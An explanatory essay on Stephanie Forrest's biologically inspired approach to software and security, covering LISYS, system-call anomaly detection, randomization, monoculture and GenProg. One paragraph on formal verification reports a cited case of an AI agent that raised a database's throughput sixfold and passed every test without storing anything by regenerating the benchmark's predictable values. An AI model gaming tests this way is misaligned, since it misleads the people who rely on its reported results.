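# Stephanie Forrest on computing and cybersecurity as complex adaptive systems

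## Forrest's argument that software and networks behave like living systems

Stephanie Forrest is a computer scientist who applies ideas from biology to software, computer security and the Internet. She received her doctorate from the University of Michigan in 1985 under John Holland. According to LSA Magazine (2017), Holland imagined strings of binary code as genes that could evolve into better versions of themselves, and called the method the genetic algorithm. Forrest taught at the University of New Mexico, moved to Arizona State University in 2017, and is on the external faculty of the Santa Fe Institute, a private research centre that studies complex systems. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Stephanie Forrest*, she was also a senior science adviser on cyberpolicy at the US Department of State in 2013–2014.

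Forrest treats computing as a complex adaptive system, one whose many parts change their behaviour in response to one another and so produce patterns nobody designed. Suppose the administrators of an office network add a second login step, such as a code on a phone. Users who now feel safe may pick weaker passwords. *Challenges in cybersecurity*, a 2023 paper by Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues, including Forrest, warns of this effect in comparing immune systems with computer security. Attackers then look for the machines where a password alone still works, and the network ends up with a level of security that no administrator chose.

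Forrest argues that networked software is a complex adaptive system, like an immune system or an ecosystem, and concludes that engineers should build it on the principles that keep living things going. In a September 2013 newspaper article, she wrote that computers share with organisms a level of complexity and a kind of threat, but she denied that they are alive or about to take over. Harvard Business Review had published her essay "The Complex Science of Cyber Defense" that June, according to her web page, *Stephanie Forrest*. In a conference talk, *The Complex Science of Cyber-Defense*, Forrest (2015) compared computer attacks with parasites, bullies in social networks and rogue nations, and asked how social norms and economic incentives affect all of them.

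### From modules to an ecosystem

Forrest, Balthrop and colleagues (2002) make this argument most fully in *Computation in the Wild*, a book chapter that circulated before it appeared in print in 2005. They start by observing that engineers keep large programs manageable by dividing them into modules that interact little, so that a programmer can understand or replace one module without touching the rest. They call such a design "linear" because the whole is no more than the sum of its modules, as in the linear equations of physics, where the sum of two solutions is also a solution.

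This independence exists only in the design and disappears when the program runs. A compiler, which translates source code for the machine, produces faulty code if its table of names is wrong. In an object-oriented program, one object acts on a message without checking where it came from. A parallel process may wait forever for a reply that never arrives. Each module depends on the others being correct, on time and not malicious. That is a reasonable assumption inside one machine with one owner, but on the Internet the modules have many owners, including attackers.

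Forrest and her co-authors describe computing as a software ecosystem that nobody controls as a whole, in which programs, computers and people share an environment and affect one another's survival and spread. Programs in it have something like reproductive success. Software that people copy persists, while a component that they stop copying, perhaps because a patch has replaced it, is an evolutionary dead end. They conclude from this that computing has a truly evolutionary history, and that "evolution does not anticipate, it reacts".

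The chapter argues that programmers' foresight need not stop a process from being evolutionary once the system is too large for any single point of control. In the abstract of a later talk, Forrest wrote that programmers like to think of software as intelligent design, but large systems evolve inadvertently through the separate actions of many people. The biologist François Jacob had contrasted evolution, which tinkers with what is at hand, with the engineer, who works to a plan. Schrom and colleagues argue that software engineers mostly tinker too, because new versions must work with old ones and reusing code costs less than starting again. They also ask whether anyone could look at an immune system, a cryptography system and a company's business software and tell which had evolved. The cryptography system would probably be the easiest to classify, since its designers can usually give a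 reason for each part.

This is good evidence that nobody designed the whole, but weaker support for the recommendation to build as biology does. Software is selected when people copy it, and they choose software that is cheap, familiar and compatible with what they have. The chapter lists similar reasons for the uniformity of computers, which it presents as a danger. The evolutionary process that Forrest finds in computing has therefore worked against diversity, one of the principles she wants engineers to adopt, so those principles have to be justified by their results.

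### Seven principles and a web server

Forrest and colleagues name seven principles: modularity, autonomy, redundancy, adaptability, distribution, diversity and disposable components. Their best example of software that already follows some of these principles is Apache, an open-source web server.

Apache runs one long-lived parent process that only starts and manages worker processes. Each worker answers a set number of page requests and then exits, and the parent starts another. If a programming error loses *m* bytes of memory at every request, a server with a single permanent process will have lost *t* × *m* bytes after *t* requests, and the loss will grow until the machine fails. If Apache has *w* workers and each exits after *n* requests, the loss never exceeds *w* × *n* × *m*, however long the server runs. The site stays up even if nobody finds the error. The chapter compares the workers'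 planned exits with apoptosis, the programmed death of cells in a body.

This design shows several of the seven principles. The workers are separate modules, some are spares (redundancy), all are disposable, and the server starts and retires them without waiting for an operator (autonomy). Distribution, or having no single point of failure, is only partial because everything still depends on the parent process. Adaptability is broader, and the chapter divides it into adaptation, in which a component changes its own rules to suit its surroundings, and homeostasis, in which a system adjusts to disturbances to keep its internal conditions steady. Operating systems already have a kind of homeostasis when they ration memory and processor time. But they ration fairly, so under extreme load every program slows until none is usable.

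Apache's scheme lacks diversity. Every worker runs the same code, so a request that crashes one can crash the next. Identical copies protect against the failure of a component but not against a flaw in its design, whereas a cell often has a second, different molecular pathway that does the same job. The same weakness across many machines is called a monoculture, in which a population of computers runs the same software and so shares its flaws. *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (2025), a recent version of the argument by other researchers, still finds a dangerous monoculture, with Windows, macOS and Linux dominant. It proposes having AI models write small mutations into the network software of individual machines, contain them, and measure their effect on the network.

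Five years before the chapter, *Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) gave a longer list of eleven principles, drawn from the vertebrate immune system alone. Distribution, diversity and disposability are on both lists. Most of the others concern defence more than the construction of software: several layers of protection, automatic response and repair, a constantly changing set of detectors, identifying a program by its behaviour, detecting new kinds of attack, and matching attackers in numbers.

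The remaining two principles depart furthest from ordinary security practice. One is imperfect detection. No defender can build a precise detector for every possible attack, so a detector that loosely recognizes many attacks is useful even though it is less efficient against any particular one. The other is to have no trusted components. Security engineers usually protect a small core and let everything else rely on it. The body has no such core, since pathogens can infect immune cells too, and other immune cells then deal with them. Forrest's group built several of the principles into LISYS, an experimental detector of network intrusions.

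### Survival before correctness

Both lists rest on an objection to a standard aim of computer science, which is to write programs that do exactly what their specifications require. Somayaji and colleagues say traditional security assumes that people can state a security policy correctly, write programs correctly and configure systems correctly. They argue that all three assumptions are false in practice. Even a system that met them would not stay the same, because vendors, administrators and users keep changing it. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is slow and hard for a system that doesn't change, and they call it impractical for one that does.

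The 2002 chapter makes this a principle: "survival is more important than the conventional strict definitions of correctness". Forrest (2015) takes a sharper tone in her lecture slides, *The Complex Science of Cyberdefense*. She lists "the myth of perfection" first among traditional approaches to security, adds the complaint "If programmers weren't idiots …", and notes that mathematical models of correctness do not scale up to production software.

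Cost and change are separate objections to formal verification, and AI has weakened the first far more than the second. Forrest was right about cost at the time. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took roughly twenty person-years, according to *Pre-QED* (2026). But it is no longer safe to object that verification does not scale. The same paper describes a project in which AI agents write the proofs and an independent program checks them. When applied to 239 entry points (the functions through which other programs call a library) in 123 open-source libraries, this approach produced checked proofs and found hundreds of bugs. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified programs for checking the output of automatic logic solvers, and one was as fast as the fastest unverified equivalent. Lean (2026), the project behind a programming language for writing both code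 and proofs, reports that a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib from C and proved the result correct.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a programmer's test of such a proof in April 2026. The program was lean-zip, a version of zlib that AI agents had written and proved in Lean. The programmer had an AI agent attack the code, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up early. Sixteen test programs ran the code on altered inputs more than 105 million times over about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code.

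They found two bugs elsewhere. Nobody had verified the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, and a 156-byte file with a declared size of exabytes made it run out of memory. The deeper bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes, but it calculated that sum in arithmetic that wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. For *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the program therefore reserved only 23 bytes and then accepted far more.

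This gives some support to both sides. A compression library has a fixed job, and for that job a proof worked better than any fault-tolerance scheme probably would. But the remaining faults were where a sound module relied on an unsound one, which is where the 2002 chapter said to look.

More proof would have caught the archive bug, but other omissions are harder to repair. As Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a proof shows that a program meets its written requirements in every situation that a model of its environment allows. The people who depend on the program want it to do what they intend in the real world. The difference between the requirements and their intent is the requirement gap, and the difference between the model and the real world is the model gap. An AI agent asked to speed up a simple database exploited both. It raised throughput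 sixfold and passed every correctness test without storing anything, by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values when asked for them.

One of lean-zip's main theorems shows how the requirement gap arises. For any input *x* smaller than a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed version gives back the original: *D*(*C*(*x*)) = *x*. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy this equation without compressing anything. The theorem also doesn't cover files that *C* did not produce, which are the files an attacker sends. The library goes beyond this equation with other proofs about the compression format itself, but somebody had to think of each one. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software that AI agents wrote and proved, lists "a correct proof of a wrong specification" as a remaining risk. It also excludes leaks of secrets through a program's timing from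 its guarantees, unless its tools happen to test for them.

The checker can also fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a bug in Lean to get a tiny bogus proof of the theorem past the checker; the bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The verifiers' responses to such risks look rather like Forrest's advice. Lean's developers provide diversity by hosting independent versions of the kernel, the small program that checks each proof, in C++, Rust and Lean, so that a flaw in one may not affect the others. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* trusts no agent, solver or translation by default, which is close to the 1997 principle of no trusted components, though it still has to trust kernels, compilers, a few parsers and the specifications.

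Forrest's objection about change has held up better than her objection about cost. Krentsel and colleagues observe that models of the environment become outdated as software, hardware and operating procedures change. For example, a driver update that reduces the available memory can break a program that passed every check. Agents can now redo a proof after each change, which nobody had reason to expect in 1997, but they cannot settle whether the requirements still match what people want. Krentsel and colleagues expect human judgement on that question to become a bottleneck.

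Forrest and her co-authors acknowledged from the outset that the principle of survival has a limit. Computer security has five aims: confidentiality, integrity, availability, accountability and correctness. Survival covers only integrity and availability. Immune systems do not protect secrets, which Somayaji and colleagues call "probably the most important limitation of the analogy". A server that leaks its users' passwords and restarts a second later has survived, but it has not kept the passwords secret. Putting survival first therefore suits a web server but not a cipher, which is useless unless it is exactly correct. A large system contains both kinds of part, and its designers can use proofs for parts like the cipher and disposable workers for parts like the web server.

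### Three claims of different strength

Forrest's writing contains at least three claims about biology and computing, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The most modest version of Forrest's argument is that biology is a good source of ideas, and a single working example is enough to support it. In *Stephanie Forrest’s unique integration of computation, biology and health*, an interview with Campbell (2024), Forrest cites address space randomization, which makes each computer's memory layout different and which virtually every vendor's operating system now uses by default. The technique would still be a success even if computers and organisms had nothing else in common.

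A stronger claim is that computing and biology share principles, so that what holds for defence in one is evidence about defence in the other. Forrest's remark to her colleagues that "biology is the true science of security", quoted in LSA Magazine, fits this claim. So does her answer when Campbell asked what she would do with $100 million. She said she would develop a new approach to engineering for systems that live in evolving environments, in which she includes antibiotics, cancer treatment, social networks and self-driving cars. The claim requires the same principle to succeed in both fields for the same reason, so one working device is not enough to support it.

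Forrest's strongest claim is what her 2015 slides call the "strong biology hypothesis", that software has acquired biological properties through inadvertent evolution. This is a claim about history, and it could be true without being useful. Her main evidence is that many random changes to a program leave it still passing its tests, much as many genetic mutations leave an organism no worse off. But a property can resemble a biological one and have a different origin. Notes on Forrest's 2021 keynote lecture by Langdon, who maintains a bibliography of research on evolved programs, include the comment that this tolerance could arise in many ways. The hypothesis therefore also needs evidence of how programs acquired this tolerance.

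Forrest ends the 2002 chapter by warning that every analogy between computing and life depends on choosing the right level of abstraction, which keeps what matters for processing information and discards the rest. For computer vision the level is fairly clear, because a camera and an eye both take in light. A computer immune system never encounters living viruses, so its designers must decide what in a network corresponds to a cell, a protein or an infection, and with so much freedom they can easily choose badly. The 1997 paper also warns that imitation may bring in assumptions that suit the body but not a computer.

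Schrom and colleagues compare the two kinds of defence point by point. Both face varied and changing attackers, must avoid harming what they protect, and work at scales from one individual to a whole population. Schrom and colleagues argue that their goals are alike too. Natural selection favours immune systems that raise their host's lifetime reproduction, and the market favours security products that keep their users. This parallel is loose, since sales depend on much besides protection. Natural selection can also produce results that a customer might not accept. It does not act directly on a host's comfort, or on its health after it has finished reproducing, which may be why bodies tolerate some chronic infections and why immunity declines in old age.

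The paper acknowledges that the attackers differ more. Parasites are under selection to reproduce, whereas people who attack computers may want money, data, sabotage or political influence, and many do not care whether their program persists. Comparisons therefore have to be made case by case. Spyware that collects data for months is far more like a dormant herpesvirus than like Ebola, which spreads by destroying its host quickly. Economic pressure towards standard products also discourages diversity in computing, and the paper finds that immune systems vary their defences at more levels than computer security does.

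The biological principles also have a drawback. Decentralized defenders have to communicate, and an attacker can forge or intercept any signal between them. Immune cells seem to cope by being noisy, with a response that depends on the sum of many variable signals, so one false signal has little effect.

The immune system has many overlapping layers, and Schrom and colleagues describe how these could accumulate with no benefit at all. Among proteins that work together, more of the possible mutations increase their dependence on one another than reduce it, and the ones that increase it are harder to reverse, so chance alone makes the system more complex. If some of the immune system's machinery arose this way, its presence in the body is no reason to build it into a computer, and engineers have to find out by experiment which parts are worth copying.

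## Experiments with defences built on biological principles

Forrest's group applied biological principles in LISYS, a network intrusion detector that Steven Hofmeyr designed for his doctoral dissertation. Many commercial detectors look for the signatures of known attacks, which produces few false alarms but misses attacks that nobody has catalogued. LISYS instead uses anomaly detection, learning what normal activity looks like and flagging departures from it. Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest (2003), in *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System*, call this one-class learning, because the system trains only on normal traffic. Without examples of attacks, the data don't show where normal activity ends, so the designers' assumptions matter a great deal.

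### How LISYS works

LISYS monitors only SYN packets, the messages a computer sends to open a connection with another. It compresses each packet into a 49-bit string: eight bits for the computer on the local network, 32 for the address at the other end, one for the direction and eight for the kind of service. It treats strings that occur regularly as normal.

A detector is also a string of 49 bits, which LISYS generates at random. LISYS tests each new detector for a few days and deletes it if it matches any connection on the network during that time. This procedure, negative selection, imitates what happens to immune cells called T cells as they mature in the thymus. The surviving detectors match only connections that did not occur during the test.

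In *Computer Immunology*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (1997) prefer negative detectors to a list of normal connections because the detectors are easy to spread over many machines. On a single machine, a list would work just as well. If the list were split between computers, each would have to check with the others before classifying a connection as abnormal, but a match with one negative detector is enough to classify it. Every computer can therefore run its own detectors, following the principle of distribution, and an attacker has no central monitor to disable.

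There are about 560 trillion possible strings, so detectors that required an exact match would be nearly useless. LISYS counts a match when two strings agree in at least *r* neighbouring positions, which puts the principle of imperfect detection into practice. With *r* = 10, there are 49 − 10 + 1 = 40 windows where ten consecutive bits could agree. Two random strings agree throughout any one window with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Adding up 40 such chances gives 3.9%, but that counts a long run of agreement several times. It is better to count each run where it starts. A run starting at the first position has a probability of 1/1,024. A run starting at any of the other 39 positions also needs a disagreement just before it, which halves the probability:

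1/1,024 + 39/2,048 ≈ 2%

Each detector therefore covers about a fiftieth of all possible connections. With *r* = 12, it would cover only about 0.5%.

Detectors with broad coverage take many attempts to generate, because most random strings match something normal. If normal connections were unrelated to one another, a random detector would match none of *N* connections with probability 0.98ᴺ, which is about 7% for 131 connections and 0.004% for 500. Real connections resemble one another, which improves the odds. Even so, Forrest and colleagues acknowledge in their 2002 chapter that the number of attempts grows roughly exponentially with the size of the normal set. Faster methods exist for a set that doesn't change, but the group found random generation good enough for live traffic.

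No trial is long enough to expose a detector to every harmless connection, so LISYS has other ways to limit false positives, including an activation threshold. A detector raises an alarm only after about ten matches, and its match count decays over time. This works because an attack tends to make many similar connections quickly, while unusual but harmless connections are more spread out. The threshold supports adaptability and autonomy because it lets LISYS ignore small errors without human intervention.

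When a LISYS detector raises an alarm, a human operator has about a day to confirm it. Without confirmation, LISYS deletes the detector. A confirmed detector may become a long-lived memory detector, which needs only a single match to raise an alarm. Operators can therefore ignore false alarms, but if they are away for a day, LISYS also deletes detectors that were right.

Ordinary detectors are disposable. The system deletes each one at random, after a week or two on average, and replaces it with a new one. This turnover lets the system adapt as normal traffic changes. It also moves the gaps in coverage, so an attacker cannot keep using the same one.

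A computer cannot detect some abnormal connections, because any detector that matched them would also match something normal. To add diversity, each computer rearranges the 49 bits in its own fixed order before looking for matches. Each order puts different bits next to each other, so one computer may detect a connection that another misses.

### Tests on two networks

Hofmeyr and Forrest (2000), in *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*, tested LISYS with records from 50 computers in their department and logs of seven real intrusions, most of them probes for weaknesses. In simulations with 100 detectors per computer, LISYS detected all seven and averaged 1.8 false positives a day, at a time when specialists considered anything under ten very low. Raising the activation threshold from one to ten cut false positives nearly tenfold, and human confirmation cut them by a factor of three.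 Memory helped raise the share of 1,000 abnormal connections that LISYS recognized from 25% at first to 75% when they appeared again 20 days later.

The set-up partly explains the low rate of false positives. Hofmeyr and Forrest removed traffic to web and file servers, which constantly connect with new computers and so have no stable pattern. They also simulated normal traffic by drawing connections at random, in proportion to how often each had occurred over 50 days. Such traffic does not drift or come in realistic bursts, and a burst of harmless new connections could reach the activation threshold and trigger a false alarm.

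A later test used real sequences of traffic, but from a much smaller network. Over two weeks in November 2001, the group recorded 22,329 connection requests on a network of six computers behind a firewall, and trained LISYS on the first 15,000. Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman (2002) describe the data in detail in *Revisiting LISYS*. The group ran the analysis offline on one computer, using a simplified LISYS without human confirmation, memory detectors or separate bit orderings. It had 6,000 detectors, *r* = 10 and an activation threshold of ten.

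The group then added three sets of attacks, which they had generated with a security scanner:

- **Mixed attacks.** LISYS clearly detected two of the five, an attempt to overload an outside computer and an attack on a file server.
- **A stealthy scan for open ports, followed by a noisy one.** LISYS found nothing in the first half of the data. In the second half its alarms were no stronger than in normal traffic, but they came in clusters.
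- **A full port scan of several machines.** LISYS raised far more alarms than it had in normal traffic.

Most of these attacks were only probes for weaknesses. Forrest and colleagues argue that a real break-in would create more traffic and be easier to detect. That is plausible for attacks that open many connections, but not for those that need only a few. Monitoring only SYN packets also imposed a more basic limit. Balthrop and colleagues cite an informal survey suggesting that even a perfect detector restricted to these packets would find at most about 40% of common kinds of attack.

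### What diversity gained and lost

Forrest and colleagues used the same data to test diversity directly. They generated 100 sets of 5,000 detectors and gave each set its own random ordering of the bits. They ran each set on 396 attack strings and 26 normal ones, none of which had appeared in training. An ideal set would match every attack string and no normal ones. LISYS's original ordering matched 334 attack strings and 17 normal ones, and almost every random ordering did better.

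They think the original ordering probably put the less useful bits in the middle. A bit at either end of the string belongs to only one of the 40 windows, while a bit in the middle belongs to ten. The useful regularities seemed to lie at the ends, which identify the local computer and the service. The regularities in the middle, which holds the remote address, did not last beyond the training data. Shuffling breaks these up and moves some of the useful bits into more windows.

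Pooling all 100 sets caught all 396 attack strings but also flagged all 26 normal ones. The pool misses a string only if every set misses it. If each set independently misses a string with probability *q*, then *k* sets all miss it with probability *qᵏ*, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, for both hostile and harmless strings. The pool had lost the ability to generalize and flagged everything that was not in the training data, as a list of known connections would have done.

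The share of flagged strings that came from attacks fell only from 95% to 94%, but the test contained 15 times as many attack strings as new normal ones. The extra false positives would matter much more on a working network, where new but harmless strings usually far outnumber attacks. This test counted single matches, so an activation threshold would suppress some of the false positives. Forrest and colleagues also suggest keeping only the orderings that produce few false positives.

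These results bear on a dispute about negative selection. Jungwon Kim and Peter Bentley had tried it on strings of 33 symbols with ten possible values each. With *r* = 4, they failed to generate a single valid detector in a day. With *r* = 9, detectors were easy to generate but covered too little, and Kim and Bentley concluded that the method had "severe scaling problems". Balthrop and colleagues reply that these were two extremes, since a detector with *r* = 4 matches roughly 100,000 times as many strings as one with *r* = 9. They are right that two settings are too few to reject the method. But LISYS's designers had unknowingly picked one of the worst orderings of their 49 bits, so a good representation is evidently hard to choose.

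In *Immunology, Diversity, and Homeostasis*, Somayaji (2007) was unenthusiastic about work he had contributed to. He wrote that research on negative selection had largely moved from security to machine learning. This did not surprise him, because the method suits a body with billions of disposable cells, and computers are not built that way. Forrest and colleagues judge LISYS weakest in autonomy, because it cannot respond to an attack and depends on a person to confirm its alarms.

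### Anomaly detection inside one computer

Forrest's group had more practical success with single programs. A running program makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or reserve memory. For a 1997 article, Forrest and colleagues listed every sequence of six consecutive calls that a program made in normal use. The list for the mail program sendmail had only 891 sequences. When the group tried several common intrusions on three programs, generally between 1% and 20% of the sequences made during an intrusion were not on the program's list. They did not use negative selection, because the work did not have to be distributed on a single computer.

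Somayaji then built pH, short for "process homeostasis", which responds to such anomalies without waiting for an operator. It delays a program's system calls in proportion to the number of recent anomalies. A harmless anomaly causes a delay too short to notice, while a program that behaves very strangely slows almost to a stop. pH limits the harm from false positives, whereas LISYS tries to make them rare. Limiting the harm is probably the better approach for a system that has to act on its own.

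By 2007 Sana Security was selling a product based on system calls. Forrest and Beauchemin (2007), in *Computer immunology*, call this the most mature application of the immune analogy to security, but they say false positives had kept anomaly detection from widespread use. One reason is that programs keep showing new normal behaviour. In a four-month trial of a printing program, the list of normal sequences grew from 171 to 354. Somayaji adds that administrators often could not tell what an anomaly meant. Attackers can also escape notice by imitating normal behaviour.

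### Making every copy of a program different

A defence that does not have to recognize attacks avoids this problem. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) proposed randomizing each copy of a program while preserving its specified behaviour. Programming languages leave many details open, such as where in memory a program keeps its variables, but these are the same in nearly every copy, so an attack that depends on one of them works on thousands of machines.

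Their prototype was a modified compiler. Whenever a program reserved more than 16 bytes of temporary storage, the compiler added between 8 and 64 extra bytes, in steps of eight. This padding was meant to stop buffer overflows, in which an attacker sends more input than the program has room for, and the excess overwrites data controlling what the program does next. The attacker has to know how far away that data is, and the padding changes the distance. The padding stopped a known attack on a Linux printing program. Two other programs ran almost as fast with it as before and used an estimated 10–15% more memory for temporary storage. The prototype was tested against only one simple attack, and they noted that the padding did not hide everything an attacker might use.

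Choosing randomly among eight amounts of padding takes three random bits, so a blind guess succeeds with probability 1/2³, or one in eight. Even this helps against a worm that tries each machine once, because the worm would take over about 1,000 of 8,000 machines instead of all of them. With *n* random bits the probability is 1/2ⁿ, which for 16 bits is about 1 in 65,000.

An attacker who can retry is much harder to stop. If a layout has n random bits and stays the same, an attacker needs (2ⁿ + 1)/2 guesses on average, which is 4.5 for three bits and about 33,000 for 16. At one guess a second, guessing 16 bits would take about nine hours on average. Choosing a new layout after every failure only doubles the average, as one more random bit would. Limiting the number of attempts is usually more effective. Two of Forrest's principles conflict here, because a wrong guess tends to crash the program.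 A server that immediately replaces crashed workers, as Apache does, stays up but also gives the attacker another guess.

Later researchers randomized much more than padding. Forrest worked on instruction-set randomization, which encodes a program's instructions with a secret key and decodes them just before they run, so that code injected by an attacker turns into nonsense. Other researchers developed address space randomization, which Forrest cited to Campbell. According to Somayaji, Windows Vista and many versions of Linux used it by 2007. He places address space randomization in the same line of work as the 1997 prototype, but that doesn't prove its developers got the idea from Forrest's group.

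Somayaji also observes that "the solutions are not biological at all". Living things owe their diversity to sexual reproduction, death and the splitting of species, and a compiler that adds random padding has nothing equivalent. Address randomization therefore supports only the most modest version of Forrest's argument, that biology is a good source of ideas.

### The dispute over monoculture

Randomization leaves everyone running the same program. Some security experts wanted to go further by having people use different programs, and in 2003 a group of them warned that Microsoft's dominance had created a dangerous monoculture. Daniel Geer defended this view against Dave Aucsmith in *Monoculture* (2003). Geer's main fear was cascade failure, in which every infected computer attacks others. Such an attack spreads most easily when computers are alike, so he saw platform diversity as the only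 answer.

Aucsmith replied that diversity is expensive, because a business with several kinds of computer pays more to buy and maintain them and has to develop its own applications for each. He pointed out that airlines do not fly as many types of aircraft as possible just to guard against a design defect in one of them. He also used the biological analogy against the case for diversity, noting that organisms with different defences still share much of their basic biochemistry.

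Bruce Schneier had signed the 2003 warning, but in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) he found three flaws in its argument. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, which helps explain why the Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity also takes expertise, and one system secured by experts is safer than two run by less skilled people. Finally, two operating systems provide very little diversity compared with the millions of genomes in a species, and they give an attacker two sets of flaws to choose from.

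Much of the disagreement is about which losses matter most. Suppose two operating systems each have an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw that attackers find before the maker does. A company that divides its machines equally between them loses 10% of its machines on average, just as it would with one system. The chance of losing all of them falls from 10% to 1%, but the chance of losing at least some rises from 10% to 19%. Using two systems is therefore better for someone who fears the collapse of a whole network, as Geer did, but worse if an attacker can use any compromised machine to reach the rest.

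Birman and Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reached a similar conclusion for the US Air Force, which planned to put almost identical software on its desktop computers. They expected uniformity to reduce configuration mistakes, because experts could prepare one configuration with great care, but to make flaws in the software itself more dangerous, since every machine would share them. Diversity would make the trust between machines easier to exploit, because an attacker could enter through the weakest one. They advised the Air Force to go ahead with uniform desktops and add address randomization.

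This compromise keeps most of the benefits of uniformity, including easier repair, since one fix can serve every machine with the same flaw. But the protection is only probabilistic, and it often turns a break-in into a crash. For a military command system that must stay available, a crash may be nearly as harmful as the break-in. Crashing also reverses Forrest's priority of survival, because the program protects its data by stopping. Randomization cannot remove a flaw in what a program is supposed to do, because every copy preserves that behaviour.

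## Experiments on mutated and evolved programs, and what they imply for learning systems

Forrest's group randomized the layout of programs and also made random changes to their instructions, which can alter what a program does. Most programmers would expect such changes to break the program almost every time.

A neutral mutation is a random change to a program after which it still passes its test suite, the set of inputs and expected outputs that programmers use to judge whether it works. Mutational robustness is the fraction of random changes that are neutral. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, give an example from quicksort, a routine that moves the smaller values in a list to the left and the larger ones to the right, and then sorts each part in the same way:

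```
if (right > left) {
    // separate smaller values from larger ones
    quick(left, r);     // sort the left part
    quick(l, right);    // sort the right part
}
```

Swapping the last two lines makes the program sort the right part first. The two parts do not overlap, so the finished list is the same.

Schulte and colleagues, who include Forrest, measured mutational robustness in 22 programs. Fourteen were in real use (the web server lighttpd, for example), four came from a collection for testing research, and four were short sorting routines. The group copied a random statement to another place, deleted one, or swapped two, both in the C source code and in the assembly instructions compiled from it. They changed only code that the tests ran, because a change anywhere else would pass automatically. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still passed every test.

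In her 2015 slides, Forrest argues that this contradicts the idea that programs are fragile. She also counts it as support for her "strong biology hypothesis" about how software evolved.

### How much damage the tests miss

Software testers have made random mutants for decades, but when a mutant passes the tests, they usually conclude instead that the tests have a gap. On that reading, the 36.8% figure mostly measures poor testing.

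The results partly support this reading. Mutational robustness averaged 26.7% for the sorting routines, whose tests ran every statement, and 29.8% for the research programs, whose tests were nearly as thorough. It averaged 43.7% for the programs in real use, whose tests ran only about 38% of the statements on average. If 27% of mutations were truly harmless in every program, then in the programs in real use another 17% of mutations would be causing damage that the tests missed. This is only an illustration, since large programs may differ from sorting routines in other ways.

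Comparing two test suites on the same program avoids this difficulty. For the audio encoder oggenc, 22.1% of assembly mutations were neutral under one suite and 72.3% under another, even though the second suite had more tests and ran more of the program. A suite that reaches more code may check much of it only lightly. For two other programs, the choice of suite made little or no difference at the assembly level. Schulte and colleagues conclude that robustness does not depend strongly on the tests, but the oggenc result is hard to reconcile with that.

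Weak tests do not explain all neutral mutations. The group examined by hand 35 neutral variants of another sorting routine, bubble sort, and all of them sorted correctly. At least 29 behaved differently from the original, for example by printing different spacing or doing redundant work. When the group tested bubble sort only for crashes, without checking its output, the share of neutral mutations rose to 84.8%.

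Forrest is therefore right that programs are less fragile than people tend to assume, but about a quarter is a safer estimate than 36.8% for the share of mutations that are harmless. Even that estimate is based on small programs, because nobody in the study checked a large program's neutral variants by hand.

The sorting routines also cast doubt on the evolutionary explanation suggested by Schulte and colleagues, that programmers unintentionally selected for robustness by keeping code that survived years of edits and accidents. The routines came from a website of programming examples and probably had little such history, yet between 21% and 30% of their mutations were neutral. The share also varied with the programming language. In assembly code, the average ranged from 18.6% for routines written in OCaml to 39.5% for those written in C++. A simpler explanation is that any task has many correct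 programs, and some of them are a single edit apart.

Selection could still add to this robustness. The group took a sorting routine through 250 rounds of mutation, keeping 100 neutral variants each time, and robustness rose. It rose slightly even when they rejected any variant longer than the original, so the buildup of useless instructions can't be the whole cause. This shows that robustness can evolve in software, but not that it did in the programs people use. Comparing old, heavily edited code with new code for the same task would test that more directly.

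Neutral variants may also be useful as a source of diversity. The group planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each, without using any test that revealed the bugs. At least one variant avoided the bug in 12 of the 55 cases. Most of these accidental repairs changed code elsewhere so that the bug no longer had any effect. A variant that avoids one bug may introduce another that the tests miss, so a person would still have to examine it.

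### Repairing programs by evolution

With Westley Weimer, then at the University of Virginia, Forrest developed GenProg to search for bug repairs. A user supplies the program's source code, a set of tests that it passes and at least one test that it fails because of the bug. GenProg makes a population of altered copies, typically 40, and runs tests on each. Copies that pass more tests are more likely to become parents of the next generation. GenProg combines changes from pairs of parents, mutates the results and repeats the process until one copy passes every test or time runs out.

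GenProg's original mutations were the same copy, delete and swap operations as in the robustness experiments. As Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012) explain in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, GenProg takes every statement it inserts from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a program already contains the material for its own repairs. It also concentrates on places where the bug is likely to be, giving a statement that only the failing tests run ten times the weight of one that passing tests run too. The 2012 version replaced swapping, which had rarely worked, with an operation that substitutes one statement for another.

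A small repair shows how this works. On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's Zune music players froze. The fault was in code that converts a count of days since the start of 1980 into a year:

```
while (days > 365) {
    if (isLeapYear(year)) {
        if (days > 366) {
            days -= 366;    // GenProg deletes this line
            year += 1;
        }
        // GenProg inserts "days -= 366;" here
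    } else {
        days -= 365;
        year += 1;
    }
}
```

For 31 December 2008, the count starts at 10,593. After the loop has subtracted the 28 years from 1980 to 2007, 366 days remain. That is more than 365, so the loop continues, but it is not more than 366, so nothing changes and the loop never ends.

In the example in Forrest's slides, GenProg repaired a program that failed on two inputs, 366 and 10,593, and worked on five others. In the first generation, one variant gained two pieces of copied code and passed the test for 366, but it failed four of the five tests that the original program had passed. Further changes in the sixth generation made it pass all seven. GenProg then discarded a change that the tests did not require, which left one deleted line and one inserted line. The repair took 42 seconds.

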